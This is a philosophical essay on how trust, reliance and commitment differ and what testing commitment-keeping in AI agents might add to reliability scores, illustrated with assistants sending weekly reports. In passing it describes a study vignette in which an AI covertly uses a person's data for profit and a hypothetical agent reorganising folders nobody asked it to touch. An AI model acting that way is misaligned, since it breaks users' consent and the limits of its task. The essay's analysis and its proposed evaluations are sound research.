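# Reliability and commitment-keeping as two targets for evaluating AI systems

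## Reliability, reliance, trust and commitment: the basic terms

People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly measure reliability, which is roughly how often a system does what its users need. Moral philosophers have long distinguished a person's record of doing something from an obligation to do it. A neighbour who happens to put out your bins every Monday is dependable, but one who has agreed to do it owes it to you. AI systems now produce the sentences people use to make such agreements, such as "I will send it tomorrow", and researchers have begun to test what the systems do afterwards. Whether these tests measure anything new depends on what we mean by reliability, reliance, trust and commitment, which people do not clearly distinguish in everyday speech.

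Suppose that two software assistants each prepare a weekly report, one for Marta and one for Felix, and that each has sent 95 of the last 100 reports on time. Marta's assistant is set to compile the figures at the end of each week, but nobody has ever told her when to expect them. Felix's assistant messages him every Monday to say, "you will have it by Friday".

Marta and Felix have each gone without a report on five Fridays. Marta can be annoyed, think the software poor, and sensibly keep a fallback for next time. But she would have trouble explaining how anyone had wronged her, because nobody had undertaken anything. (I assume she doesn't pay a company that advertises weekly reports, since that company would have undertaken something.) Felix can make all of Marta's complaints and also say, "You told me I would have it." He can ask what happened, think that he should have heard about the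 problem on Thursday, and keep asking for the report on Saturday, since missing a deadline does not obviously cancel a promise.

It is much less clear whom Felix means by "you". It might be the assistant, the company that runs it, or nobody. Still, his complaint would make sense if a human assistant had written the Monday message, and that is enough to introduce the terms.

### What a record supports

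Reliability is how dependably a system performs as required, over repeated runs and changed conditions, whatever the reason for its performance. A report that arrives out of habit therefore counts the same toward a reliability score as one that arrives because of Monday's message. As far as their records show, the two assistants are equally reliable, but a proper measurement would also vary the conditions, for instance by feeding both of them a week of badly formatted data.

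Reliance is how Marta and Felix act on the record. The usual definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Trust* quotes from the philosopher Richard Holton, is that to rely on something happening is to plan on it, to work around the supposition that it will happen. Marta relies on her report if she schedules a Friday afternoon meeting that would be pointless without it. She can do so without being certain that the report will come, even if she knows that one in twenty doesn't.

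People can also rely on something reluctantly. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), imagined customers who keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. They have no other shop, so they count on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. They rely on the food being safe but no longer trust the people around them. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, argued that willingness is part of the difference between trust and reliance, because circumstances can force a person to rely, whereas someone who trusts is willing to do without precautions. On Faulkner's view, people don't, strictly speaking, trust a car to start or an alarm to go off, even if they say they do. They believe it is reliable, and reliability is only one part of being trustworthy.

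Trust is reliance plus something that makes it possible to be betrayed, not just disappointed. Philosophers disagree about what that something is, and their proposals include the other person's goodwill, a readiness to hold that person responsible, the person's responsiveness to being counted on, and a commitment.

This definition of trust is contested. Some theorists hold that trusting people is just judging the risk of relying on them to be low. On that view, Felix trusts his assistant no more than Marta trusts hers, since the assistants' records match. Promises could still create obligations, but trust would not be about them. Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, instead denies that trust is a form of reliance. The definition above follows the majority and is best treated as a working definition.

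### Disappointment, betrayal and Kant's neighbours

Most writers distinguish trust from mere reliance by what happens when things go wrong. Baier wrote that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". An alarm clock that fails to ring can make you miss a train, and you may get angry at it, but it hasn't betrayed you.

The standard example involving a person is the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose daily walk in eighteenth-century Königsberg was supposedly so regular that his neighbours could set their clocks by it. Baier remarked that if Kant slept in one day, the neighbours who used him as a clock might be disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down. He had no obligation to them to take the walk. Faulkner cites a comment by the political theorist Russell Hardin that for the neighbours to trust Kant to take his walk, he would have to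 take it with their interests at heart. Kant did not walk for their sake, and they did not suppose that he did.

(The history is shakier than the philosophy. Freunde Kants' *Kant's Life*, a biographical essay, traces the best-known version to the writer Heinrich Heine, who had Kant leave the house at exactly half past three in a grey coat. The essay calls the picture a caricature and credits whatever truth it contains to the influence of Kant's friend Joseph Green, an English merchant with a taste for strict routine. Nothing in the argument depends on the walks.)

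Now suppose that one neighbour's clock has stopped, and she asks Kant to pass her window at half past three on Tuesday so she can reset it. Kant agrees. On Tuesday he takes the walk he would have taken anyway, at the same time and by the same route. But if he had stayed in bed, this neighbour would have had a complaint against him, while the woman next door, who was also going to set her clock by him, would not. Kant's relation to his street is roughly that of the routine assistant to Marta. His relation to the neighbour who asked is the one that a human assistant who had written "by Friday" would have to Felix.

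The word "expect" hides this difference because it has two uses. A teacher may expect half the class to hand in the essay late, and also expect every pupil to hand it in on time. These are consistent because the first is a prediction about the pupils and the second is a requirement she holds them to. Philosophers call them predictive and normative expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on trust summarizes Margaret Urban Walker's view that people who trust someone expect that person to act as they should, and don't merely assume that they will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a compromise in which Faulkner distinguishes "predictive" trust, which is reliance plus a prediction and which nobody can betray, from "affective" trust, in which one person thinks that another ought to prove dependable and will do so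 for that reason.

The distinction is useful for evaluation because predictive and normative expectations can change independently. If Felix's assistant got worse and sent only 40 reports in 100 on time, he should stop predicting that the next one will arrive, but his claim to the report announced in Monday's message would be as valid as before (if it was ever valid). If Marta's assistant improved to 100 out of 100, she could predict with great confidence but would still have no claim on anyone.

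In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman stipulates that someone disappoints your trust exactly when they fail to do what you trusted them to do, regardless of how anyone feels or who is to blame. Under this definition, disappointment and betrayal can each occur without the other. A man who does what you trusted him to do, but only because somebody coerced him, has betrayed your trust without disappointing it. Hinchman is mainly interested in the reverse case, where someone doesn't do what she promised but stays true to the promise, because in circumstances neither party foresaw, the promised act would have worked against the needs it was meant to serve.

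Felix's five missing reports could include a case like that. The sales figures might have arrived corrupted one Thursday, and the assistant might have held back a report that would have misled him at his meeting and written to tell him so. That week would count as a failure, just like a week in which the report simply never came. In Hinchman's terms, the score of 95 out of 100 counts the weeks in which Felix was not disappointed. It doesn't show how many of the other five were betrayals, or whether any of the 95 were.

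### Commitments and promises

A commitment is a standing obligation to someone to do something. People take on commitments by promising, but also by accepting a role or by other conduct. A lifeguard on duty, for example, has a commitment to the swimmers even without speaking to them. The philosopher Katherine Hawley, whose account of trust centres on commitment, used the term very broadly to include commitments that are trivial, implicit or unwelcome.

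A promise is the speech act by which a speaker takes on a commitment to a particular hearer. A speech act is something a person does by saying something, such as opening a meeting by declaring it open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Promises* (2008) describes two unusual features of the resulting obligation. First, the promiser owes it only to the person who received the promise, whereas everyone owes the duty not to harm to everyone else. This is why Kant's second neighbour has no grounds for complaint. Second, the obligation is voluntary, since nobody has to make a promise, though anyone who makes one has to keep it.

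A promise gives the hearer more than a better prediction of what the promiser will do. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the hearer as also gaining a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promiser's actions in the matter promised. In David Owens's example, if you promise me a lift home, I acquire the right to require you to drive me.

Hinchman makes a related point about reasons. When people merely rely on someone, their reason is typically that person's track record. When they accept someone's assurance, they take themselves to have a further reason, which comes from the assurance itself and is a good one only if the speaker deserves the trust. In the first week, neither assistant has a record, so Marta has almost nothing to plan on, but Felix already has a message to plan for Friday.

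People have long been puzzled that a few words can create an obligation. David Hume called promising "one of the most mysterious and incomprehensible operations" that anyone could imagine, and compared it to transubstantiation. The Roman jurist Gaius listed question-and-answer pairs that created a binding obligation. They included solemn forms with "promise" and "guarantee" as well as the plain exchange "Will you do? I will do".

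Plain future-tense sentences can therefore bind a speaker, at least a human one, but they can also be forecasts. On a courier's tracking page, "your parcel will arrive on Friday" is usually an estimate, and "you will have rain by Friday" is a weather forecast. The wording of Felix's message allows either reading. It is more naturally read as a promise if the speaker controls the outcome and knows that the hearer will make plans around it. Felix's assistant presumably has the information to predict that Felix will make such plans.

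Commitment-keeping means taking on only commitments that one can meet, meeting them because one has them, and answering for those that one does not meet. A test of commitment-keeping would look for all three, unlike a reliability test. The requirement to meet commitments because one has them is stricter than Hawley's standard for trustworthiness, which asks only that people act in accordance with their commitments, whatever their motive.

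### AI agents and the words "I will"

A language model is a program that computes a continuation of a given text. Developers train it on a very large amount of human writing, then train it further so that its continuations read like the replies of a helpful assistant. An AI agent is a language model that calls tools over many steps. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a database, a web browser or an email account. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

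For Felix's report, the system might query the sales database, do a calculation, write a draft, correct it, and send an email. Only the tool calls change anything outside the conversation. The sentence "you will have it by Friday" is text like the rest of the output, and writing it does not by itself set a timer.

Agents produce such sentences partly because the human writing in their training data is full of them, since people use them to arrange to do things together. An assistant that never used the future tense would sound strange. Longer tasks also leave a gap between the request and the result, and a message sent during that gap will naturally describe what comes next. Agents make such statements to each other too. Developers often divide a job between several agents that exchange messages in ordinary English, and when one writes "I will update the tests", another may leave the tests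 alone because of it. This is reliance in the thin sense that one system's next steps depend on the other's announcement.

The word "agent" can mislead here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Her remark probably doesn't show that AI agents can be trusted, because she required a trusted party to have a will, and the examples given of a will in a broad sense were firms and government bodies. Software developers use "agent" for a model that runs in a loop with tools, which doesn't imply that the model has a will.

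One question is whether an AI system can bind itself by giving its word. Another is whether testing if it keeps its word would reveal anything that a reliability score does not. Answering one may not settle the other. If no AI system can owe anybody anything, Felix's complaint is properly against the company or against no one, but it would still be useful for him to know whether the Monday message makes any difference to what arrives on Friday. Alternatively, a system might take on a real obligation and still behave the same in every test as Marta's assistant, which never committed to anything.

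## What trust might add to reliance: goodwill, a stance, responsiveness

Philosophers who treat trust as reliance plus something else disagree about what that something is. Annette Baier thought it was the motives of the person being trusted, and Richard Holton thought it was the attitude of the person trusting. Karen Jones came to think it was how people respond when they know that somebody is counting on them. The choice matters a good deal for machines, because it determines whether "can we trust this system?" is a question about the system or about its users.

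### Goodwill

Baier held that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill towards you, rather than on their habits, fear or greed. The customers of her poisoned shop count on the poisoner's fear of the guards. When they buy a loaf of bread, they may also rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits and on his wish that they come to no harm, but only their reliance on that wish is trust.

She also thought of trusting as a kind of entrusting, in which one person leaves something she values in another's care, with some discretion about how to look after it. That discretion has limits, so a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant it kindly.

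In her Tanner Lectures, *Trust* (1991), Baier retold a John Updike story about a father who coaxes his three-year-old son, Harold, to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool. The father fails to catch him, and Harold goes under before his father pulls him out. Harold's mother slaps her husband. Harold grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother, although she is plainly the more dependable protector. Baier compared her to "a mother cat, or a well-programmed robot" that will always leap to defend its young. But Baier didn't think Harold was confused, because his father had meant well and misjudged what the two of them could do, and incompetence is easier to remedy than ill will.

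Her other example is a man who has given his bank a standing order to send the same flowers every year on a friend's birthday. The friend can count on the flowers, but if she said she trusted him to remember her birthday, she would have to be joking or a little bitter. Marta's weekly report is much like the flowers, since an assistant compiles it because someone once set it to.

Holton argued in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) that reliance on goodwill is neither sufficient nor necessary for trust. A confidence trickster relies on his victims' goodwill to make the trick work, but he doesn't trust them. Estranged parents may trust each other with the children while feeling no goodwill towards each other. Soldiers who put up a white flag trust the enemy not to shoot. This last case is awkward for Baier because she had listed it herself as an example of trust. She did allow that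 the goodwill might be minimal, and perhaps an enemy who holds his fire shows that much. That reply is harder to apply to a case from Onora O'Neill, recounted in Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, in which a patient may trust a doctor purely for her professionalism, without supposing that she has any goodwill towards him.

One could stretch "goodwill" to cover the doctor's conscientiousness, along with honesty and integrity. Jones did roughly this in 1996 but later thought it was a mistake. Stretched this far, "goodwill" means only that some decent motive is present, and that motive may have nothing to do with the person who is trusting.

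I think the cases of the estranged parents and the doctor count against the claim that all trust requires goodwill. Baier's account still explains why Harold's judgment of his parents makes sense, and her point also applies to machines. If trust depends on motive, a good record can't establish that an AI system deserves it. Neither can considerate language, since developers train language models to produce it. On this view, if such a system has no will, people can rely on it as they rely on the standing order, but they can't trust it.

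### The participant stance

Holton proposed that trust is reliance from the "participant stance", an idea he took from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. People take this stance when they treat someone as a fellow participant in a relationship, whose conduct they can resent or feel grateful for. They can instead treat someone as a thing to predict and manage, as a nurse might with a delirious patient. On Holton's view, trusting a person to do something means relying on that person while being ready to feel betrayed if they let you down and grateful if they don't.

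Relying on a person to do something differs from relying on it to happen, even before trust is considered. If the doors are locked, a prison governor can rely on the prisoners staying in prison without relying on them to stay. He would be relying on them if he left the doors open. Similarly, if an AI agent has never deleted a customer's files but lacks permission to delete anything, its operator has been relying on the permissions rather than on the agent.

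Holton wanted his account to explain how people can decide to trust. In a drama class, a student shuts her eyes and lets herself fall so that her classmates will catch her. She may have no settled belief that they will, and she can't simply make herself believe it. Holton thought she could still decide to trust them, by letting herself fall while ready to feel betrayed if they don't catch her. Suppose you are climbing and can grab either a rope or your friend's hand, and you think them equally reliable. Holton thought you would still have a reason to prefer the hand, because trusting your friend moves the friendship forward a little.

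Few climbers would find this persuasive during a climb. A friend, unlike a rope, can get distracted. Even if the two are equally reliable, as Holton stipulated, a climber who takes the friend's hand also risks feeling betrayed if the friend fails. If trust added only that risk to reliance, trusting would be a poor choice whenever much was at stake.

A deeper objection concerns the drama student's decision. Berislav Marušić, in *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* (2017), argued that people rely on others for practical reasons but don't trust them for such reasons. If someone offered you a hundred pounds, you could rely on a doubtful alarm clock tonight, but you could at best act as though you trusted a doubtful friend. He concluded that reliance is a kind of action, whereas trust is a belief held from the participant stance, and that trust can be a person's grounds for relying. If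 he is right, the student who falls because the exercise calls for it is relying on her classmates and may not trust them yet.

Other critics accept that people often feel betrayed when trust is broken, but deny that a readiness to feel betrayed is part of trust. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car half expecting him to abuse the privilege, hoping he will become more responsible. When he comes home two hours late, they may be cross without feeling betrayed. Some philosophers reply that the parents were only acting as if they trusted him. Critics also point to the reverse case, in which a wife who stopped trusting her husband years ago discovers an affair and feels betrayed anyway. This is a weaker objection to Holton, who can say that betrayal has other sources too. Still, both cases suggest that feelings of betrayal may track harm to a relationship more closely than they track failed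 trust.

Climbers talk about ropes betraying them, and survivors of earthquakes write that they can no longer trust the ground. Nguyen thinks such talk describes a real form of trust, an "unquestioning attitude" in which you rely on something and put its reliability out of your mind. When it fails, you feel betrayed, as you might by your own memory or shaky hands, because you had come to treat it as part of yourself. He does not think that ropes deserve moral criticism, and he offers this as one form of trust among others. But if he is right, someone who stops checking an AI system's arithmetic and then feels betrayed by a wrong total need not have taken the participant stance towards it.

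On Holton's view, then, it is largely up to users whether they trust a machine, though taking that stance may not be justified. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) argues that people who disregard a robot's own perspective, such as its intentions, its grasp of the situation or its degree of autonomy, are treating it as a reliable tool, which is reliance rather than trust.

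### Do people feel betrayed by machines?

Ryan observed in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that people don't typically associate feelings of betrayal with dogs, elevators or computers. Researchers disagree about whether betrayal requires an intention. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* describes an early line of work on betrayal involving safety products, particularly the norm that a product such as an airbag should not cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

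*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) presented participants with a betrayal in which an AI suddenly reveals after many years that it has been using a person's information to improve itself and increase profit. Fifteen participants, just over half, had mixed feelings about this, while six thought the behaviour good and six thought it bad. They talked about consent, privacy and whether the user ought to have known better, but none of them described it as a matter of the AI's loyalty. They were judging a story, however, and people who had confided in a chatbot for years might react differently.

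Economists have studied the question with trust games, in which one player can take a safe payoff or risk money on a partner, who may share the gains or keep them. *Trust Games and Beyond* describes a brain-imaging study by Aimone and colleagues in which participants played 41 rounds with people and 41 with a computer that made random choices. A person still received the partner's winnings in the computer rounds, so generosity towards a stranger could not explain any difference. Participants trusted the computer 63% of the time and the humans 49% of the time, although men accounted for the effect. The usual explanation is betrayal aversion, which means that people dislike losing money to someone's choice more than losing it to chance, but Fetchenhauer and Dunning found contrary evidence when they compared a trust game with an equivalent lottery. A random number generator is also a poor substitute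 for an AI assistant, which can make commitments such as "you will have it by Friday".

The robots in *Trust in humans and robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2019) are a closer match, because the researchers programmed them to copy decisions that people had made in similar situations. Participants invested about as much with the robots as with humans. Their social emotions differed between the two, but their non-social emotions did not. This fits Holton's picture rather well, since it looks like similar reliance with a different stance.

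*Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* reports an experiment that is closer to Felix's situation. A human player could end the game at once, with five euros for each side, or leave the outcome to a partner, which was a humanoid robot, a plain computer box or another person. The partner could then take 14 euros and leave the human with nothing, or accept ten, in which case the human had a five-in-six chance of 12 euros. A human who ended up with nothing could not tell whether the partner had taken the 14 euros or they had been unlucky. A promise from the robot made people more willing to take the risk, but only if they saw the robot as very similar to a human being. The researchers saw a similar pattern with a human partner but not with the box.

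Only one experiment here compares something like betrayal with something like incompetence in the same machine. In *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021), a person and a robot search for targets as a team over 10 to 15 rounds. The person can't see what the robot is doing and must decide each time whether to accept its score before learning it. In one condition the robot sometimes picks red targets, which cost the team 100 points and leave the robot's own score unchanged. In the other it picks pink targets, which the researchers expected people to attribute to a lack of moral integrity. The design neatly separates two reactions in the human player. But the experimenters decide which targets the robot picks in both conditions, so participants are reading the lack of integrity into the points.

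The same caution applies to all of these results, because they concern the person who trusts. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) measured how guilty players felt after exploiting a cooperative AI partner for their own gain. On a scale from zero to six, the average was 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. This difference presumably came from the players, not from a greater wrong to the AI in Japan. Feeling guilty towards a machine differs from feeling betrayed by one, but both feelings belong to the participant stance. If guilt can vary this much between countries, a user's sense of betrayal is weak evidence that the machine was capable of betraying anyone.

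### Responding to someone's dependence

In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of the account she published in 2012, Jones argued that trust is fitting when the person trusted is trustworthy, as fear is fitting when the thing feared is dangerous. People can trust someone who doesn't merit it, just as they can fear a harmless spider. An account of trust therefore needs a matching account of what makes someone trustworthy.

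Jones's earlier article, *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), still included goodwill in its account of trust. She described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that knowing you are counting on them will move them to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her remark that such optimism "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another". For example, someone waiting for a trusted friend who is late to dinner thinks of traffic before neglect. Jones recognized that this selective interpretation makes people easier to fool.

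In her later account, Jones dropped goodwill but kept the idea that a trustworthy person responds to being depended on. By counting on something, she means building an expectation into your plans so that you will be worse off if it turns out false. You can count on a river not to flood, but the river can't take that into account. Share traders take account of what other traders will do, but don't care whether anyone is counting on them. People can also treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. Jones thought this ability is why we need a concept of trustworthiness as well as one of reliability.

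By her basic definition, someone is trustworthy towards a particular person in a particular area if they are competent in that area and would treat the fact that this person is counting on them as a compelling reason to act. Stronger reasons can override this one, so trustworthy people sometimes fail to do what they were counted on to do, but they then have an explanation that excuses them. They also needn't think about the reason each time, since much trustworthy behaviour is routine until some temptation disrupts it.

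Many motives can produce this response, including friendship, compassion and professional conscience, so O'Neill's doctor passes. Fear doesn't count, because a frightened person tracks your expectations carefully only to learn what you will punish. Jones's test is to remove the prospect of punishment, make sure the person knows it, and see whether your dependence still motivates them.

She applied the same reasoning to self-interest. The political theorist Russell Hardin had argued that people are trustworthy when it is in their interest to take your interests into account, usually because they want the relationship to continue. His example came from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an army officer lends regimental funds to a merchant, Trifonov, and both profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies they ever had an arrangement. Until then, an observer who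 saw only the repayments would have had no reason to doubt him.

Jones also wanted trustworthy people to let others know what they can be counted on for, and she called those who do this accurately "richly" trustworthy. This takes some self-knowledge, because they must not advertise abilities they lack or hide the ones they have. They also have to correct impressions they never meant to give, since a person's role and past conduct are signals whether or not she intends them. She wrote, "Unsignalled or unreliably signalled trustworthiness is no use to us." On this view Felix's Monday message is a signal, and if the assistant writes it every week without checking whether the sales data has come in, it is a bad signal even in the weeks when the report arrives.

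A problem with Jones's account is that anyone can start counting on you. If a spy infiltrates a genocidal army, the army and its enemies both count on her, for opposite things, and she can't be trustworthy to both. Jones concluded that trustworthiness is not a virtue. She thought that a richly trustworthy person would tell people whose trust is unwelcome to look elsewhere. But you may not owe them even that if you never agreed to anything, and doubts of this kind led Katherine Hawley to make commitment central instead.

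### What an evaluator would look for

An evaluator who took Baier's side would have to investigate an assistant's motive for sending its reports. The assistant's own statements of concern for the user would be weak evidence, and how it uses its discretion would be more informative. When its instructions don't cover a situation, it might hold back a misleading report, or it might reorganize folders that nobody asked it to touch, like the babysitter with the purple paint. Even then, the evaluator would be inferring a motive from behaviour that could have other causes.

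On Holton's account, the relevant question is whether blame would be appropriate, and a survey of users would not settle that. The evaluator would have to ask of each failure what the system had access to, whether it could have done what was asked, and whether anyone can sensibly resent that sort of thing. Many missing reports will have mundane explanations, such as a mail server outage, for which nobody would blame a human assistant either. In some of the remaining cases, the proper target of blame may be the company.

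Jones's account is the easiest to turn into an experiment. The evaluator could give an agent the same task twice and change only whether somebody is counting on the result. In one version, Marta's calendar shows a Friday meeting that depends on the report. In the other, the report goes to an archive that nobody reads. An agent that responds to dependence should work harder in the first version to recover from corrupted data, and should warn Marta early if it can't. To guard against the Trifonov problem, the evaluator would run both versions again with no sign of an audit or reward. A separate test would compare what the agent says it can do with what it manages to do.

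The results could be hard to use. An agent that performs flawlessly in both versions may be extremely reliable, but we couldn't tell from the test whether it is responsive. An agent that tries harder for Marta than for the archive is more responsive, but whoever later needs the archive might prefer the flawless one. Marta may also be relying on her report as heavily as Felix is on his, so an agent could pass every version of this test and still treat them exactly alike, even though it made a promise only to Felix.

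## Trust as reliance on a commitment

The philosopher Katherine Hawley holds that trust, unlike mere reliance, involves a commitment, so the promise to Felix matters a great deal on her account. D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust* (2020) quotes her 2014 definitions. You trust someone to do something if you believe "that she has a commitment to doing it" and you "rely upon her to meet that commitment". You distrust her if you believe she has the commitment but don't rely on her to meet it.

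Felix therefore trusts his assistant to send the report if he believes it has a commitment to do so and plans his Friday around that commitment. If he believes in the commitment but compiles his own figures every Thursday because he doubts the report will come, he distrusts the assistant. Marta can neither trust nor distrust her assistant unless she comes to believe that it has a commitment too. These definitions depend on what Felix believes, and he could be wrong. Whether software can have a commitment at all is a separate question.

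### Why an account of trust must explain distrust

Hawley complained that philosophers treat distrust as an afterthought or confuse it with an absence of trust. She does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be wrong, and perhaps insulting, to say that she distrusts them to do it. If they did buy it, she would not owe them an apology, as people usually do when they discover that they have wrongly distrusted a friend. So distrust requires something beyond non-reliance, just as trust requires something beyond reliance, and Hawley wanted one extra condition that would explain both.

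Hawley's best-known example is a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work because she is bad at judging quantities. You stop bringing your own and eat her leftovers. One day she eats everything and you go hungry, but she owes you no apology, because she never had a commitment to feed you. Similarly, Hawley says nobody thinks a shelf has a commitment to hold their books, or blames it for coming off the wall, although people do say they trust it to hold them. You merely rely on both the colleague and the shelf, even though the colleague can make commitments. On this view, showing that an AI system is the kind of thing that can be trusted would not show that anybody is trusting it.

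Hawley (2016), in *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice*, described three ways of lacking trust in a neighbour. In the first, the neighbour has never offered to write Hawley's book chapter, so neither trust nor distrust fits. In the second, the neighbour offers to look after the garden, so one of the two attitudes must be right, but Hawley can't tell which because she has no idea whether the neighbour is trustworthy about gardens. Hawley distrusts the neighbour only in the third case, where the neighbour promises to turn her music off at midnight and Hawley knows from bitter experience that she never keeps such promises.

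We can be mistaken about whether either trust or distrust is appropriate at all and, if so, about which one. Hawley thought that the first mistake could wrong someone. For example, if a friend promises to meet you for coffee and you merely estimate the chance that she will turn up, you have not taken her promise seriously.

Accounts of trust based on motive have trouble explaining distrust. If trusting people means relying on their goodwill, as Annette Baier held, then distrusting them presumably means not relying on them because they lack it. Hawley imagined a deeply honourable person who bears her ill will and is campaigning to have her imprisoned for her crimes. Hawley can't rely on this opponent for help, but the opponent is honest and open about what she is doing, so distrust seems out of place. (The crimes were imaginary in the 2014 version, but Lewendon-Evans's review of *How To Be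 Trustworthy* quotes a later version in which they are "real and heinous".) Conversely, people who lie and cheat to get what they want merit distrust even if they wish nobody any harm.

According to Hawley, this is because the opponent never undertook to help her. If the opponent were a prosecutor with a duty to hand over evidence, Hawley could trust her to do that while dreading the verdict. A defender of Baier could answer that trust and distrust need not be symmetrical, and D'Cruz does find one asymmetry, in that distrust spreads more easily than trust from one area of a person's life to another. Still, the opponent is a problem for the view that ill will is enough for distrust.

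### How people come to have commitments

Commitments, in Hawley's sense, can come from roles and circumstances as well as from promises. They are not states of mind. If you accept an invitation to a party and then can't be bothered to go, you are still committed to going. You can also trust someone to keep a commitment to somebody else. Hawley thought that if your daughter's friend promises her a lift home and you drink several glasses of wine because of it, you are trusting the friend to keep her promise to your daughter.

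She also thought that people could create a commitment through their conduct, without promising anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her second version of the lunch story, in which the two colleagues enjoy eating together regularly. One describes what she plans to bring tomorrow, and the other says how much he is looking forward to it. If she then brings nothing, he might reasonably feel betrayed.

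A person can apparently have a commitment they never accepted, since Hawley's list allows for unwelcome commitments and for some that people have by default. But other people's expectations alone cannot create one. In a blog profile for *Featured Philosop-her*, Hawley (2015) described getting cross with a colleague who had failed to remind her of a meeting. She said the fault would be her own, because the colleague had no obligation to remind her. A reminder would have been kind, but it would not have shown that the colleague was trustworthy.

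It is hard to say exactly what separates the colleague who discussed tomorrow's lunch from the one who gave no reminder. Hawley gave examples of commitment but no explicit definition. According to Kelsall's summary of her view, people take on a commitment when they invite others, openly or tacitly, to depend on them. This fits both colleagues well, but it fits less well with commitments that circumstances impose on people who have not invited anyone to depend on them.

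This uncertainty affects what an evaluator should count as a commitment. On its own, Marta's long run of punctual reports resembles the first lunch story. But suppose she told the assistant every Wednesday that she was planning Friday's meeting around the report, and it replied with a list of the figures the report would contain. If a human assistant had written those replies, many people would think the assistant had made a commitment. An evaluator who searched the transcripts only for "I promise" would miss these exchanges.

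Commitment is also narrower than moral obligation. Hawley imagined two armed strangers meeting in the desert in the Wild West, outside the uneasy truce that holds in town. Each has an obligation not to shoot the other, but neither has undertaken, even implicitly, to respect the other's life, so she thought neither trust nor distrust was appropriate. A stranger who shot her would show "many vices, but not that of untrustworthiness". Similarly, an AI system that does something dreadful has not necessarily broken a commitment, so a test of commitment-keeping cannot replace a test of safety.

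### Restraint as part of trustworthiness

Hawley (2019), in *How to be trustworthy*, defined trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. In the chapter *Trustworthiness*, she says this requires both diligence in keeping existing commitments and caution about making new ones, and that a person's commitments must not exceed her competence.

This makes some very nice people untrustworthy. In her blog profile, Hawley described a person who can't say no, takes on too much, and then misses deadlines or does careless work. She also described someone who is friendly but wildly overestimates his own abilities. She thought many of us are untrustworthy in these ways much more often than through deliberate dishonesty. Her own examples included unanswered emails, a conference paper she had agreed to give but not begun, and the book on trustworthiness itself.

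Hawley called the opposite vice a "clean-hands" vice. Some people only offer to try to meet a deadline, and never volunteer for anything. They are infuriating to work with, but because they have few unfulfilled commitments, they can be perfectly trustworthy by Hawley's definition. She partly addressed this problem with "meta-commitments", which are commitments to take on further commitments. Someone who accepts a job as an events organizer, for example, has to commit to some dates. Without a meta-commitment, a person who avoids commitments may be a poor friend or colleague but still not be untrustworthy.

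Hawley did not require trustworthy people to have any particular motive for keeping their commitments. Kelsall's *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’* (2022) gives cases that make this harder to accept. Charlie keeps John's secret, as he promised, only because John is rich and well connected. Count Dracula's servant Renfield obeys him out of fear and a desire for immortality, and nothing could make him stop. Van Helsing helps his friends because he is their friend, but some very unlikely event might make him desert them. On Hawley's account, Renfield seems to be more trustworthy than Van Helsing, which few people would say.

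Kelsall defended her by asking what we trust each person *as*. We expect goodwill from a friend, so Charlie fails John as a friend even while he keeps the secret. We may expect a politician only to be committed to public service, for whatever reason. This seems a good answer, because the demand for a motive then comes from the relationship and not from trust itself. But Charlie has another defect that does not depend on friendship. He would reveal the secret if John lost his money, though nothing in his record so far shows this. He therefore fails the stricter standard of commitment-keeping, under which people must meet their commitments because they have them.

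### Trust without reliance

The most common objection to Hawley's definitions is that people decide not to rely on others for many reasons besides distrust. In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, Tallant (2017) described Hilary, who is shopping for a Christmas present. An online retailer promises to deliver in time for Christmas, and she knows from experience that it will. But a local shop has the same thing for less, and she likes to support local businesses, so she buys it there. She believes the retailer has a commitment but doesn't rely on the retailer to meet it, so according to Hawley's definition she distrusts the retailer, although she plainly doesn't.

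In his other case, Ethel is going on holiday and Alice promises to water her plants. Then Alistair offers too. He has been having a hard time, and Ethel thinks a daily errand would get him out of the house, so she turns Alice down. If Alice asked, "Don't you trust me?", Ethel could truthfully answer that of course she did.

Tallant proposed two repairs. Under the first, you distrust someone only if you don't rely on them "because of reservations about whether or not they can be relied upon". Under the second, you trust someone only if you believe they have the commitment and either rely on them or, if you never call on them, believe you could rely on them if you did.

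Hawley's best reply is that neither case involves a commitment still in force. The retailer promised to deliver to its customers, and Hilary never became one. Ethel released Alice from her commitment by turning her down. If Hilary and Ethel understand this, they don't believe that anyone still owes them anything, so by Hawley's definition they don't distrust anyone.

But the reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose Felix learns on Thursday that his meeting is off. He still believes that the assistant owes him the report, but his plans no longer depend on it. Under Hawley's definition, he now distrusts the assistant, when he has merely stopped needing the report. Tallant's first repair handles this case correctly and seems worth adopting.

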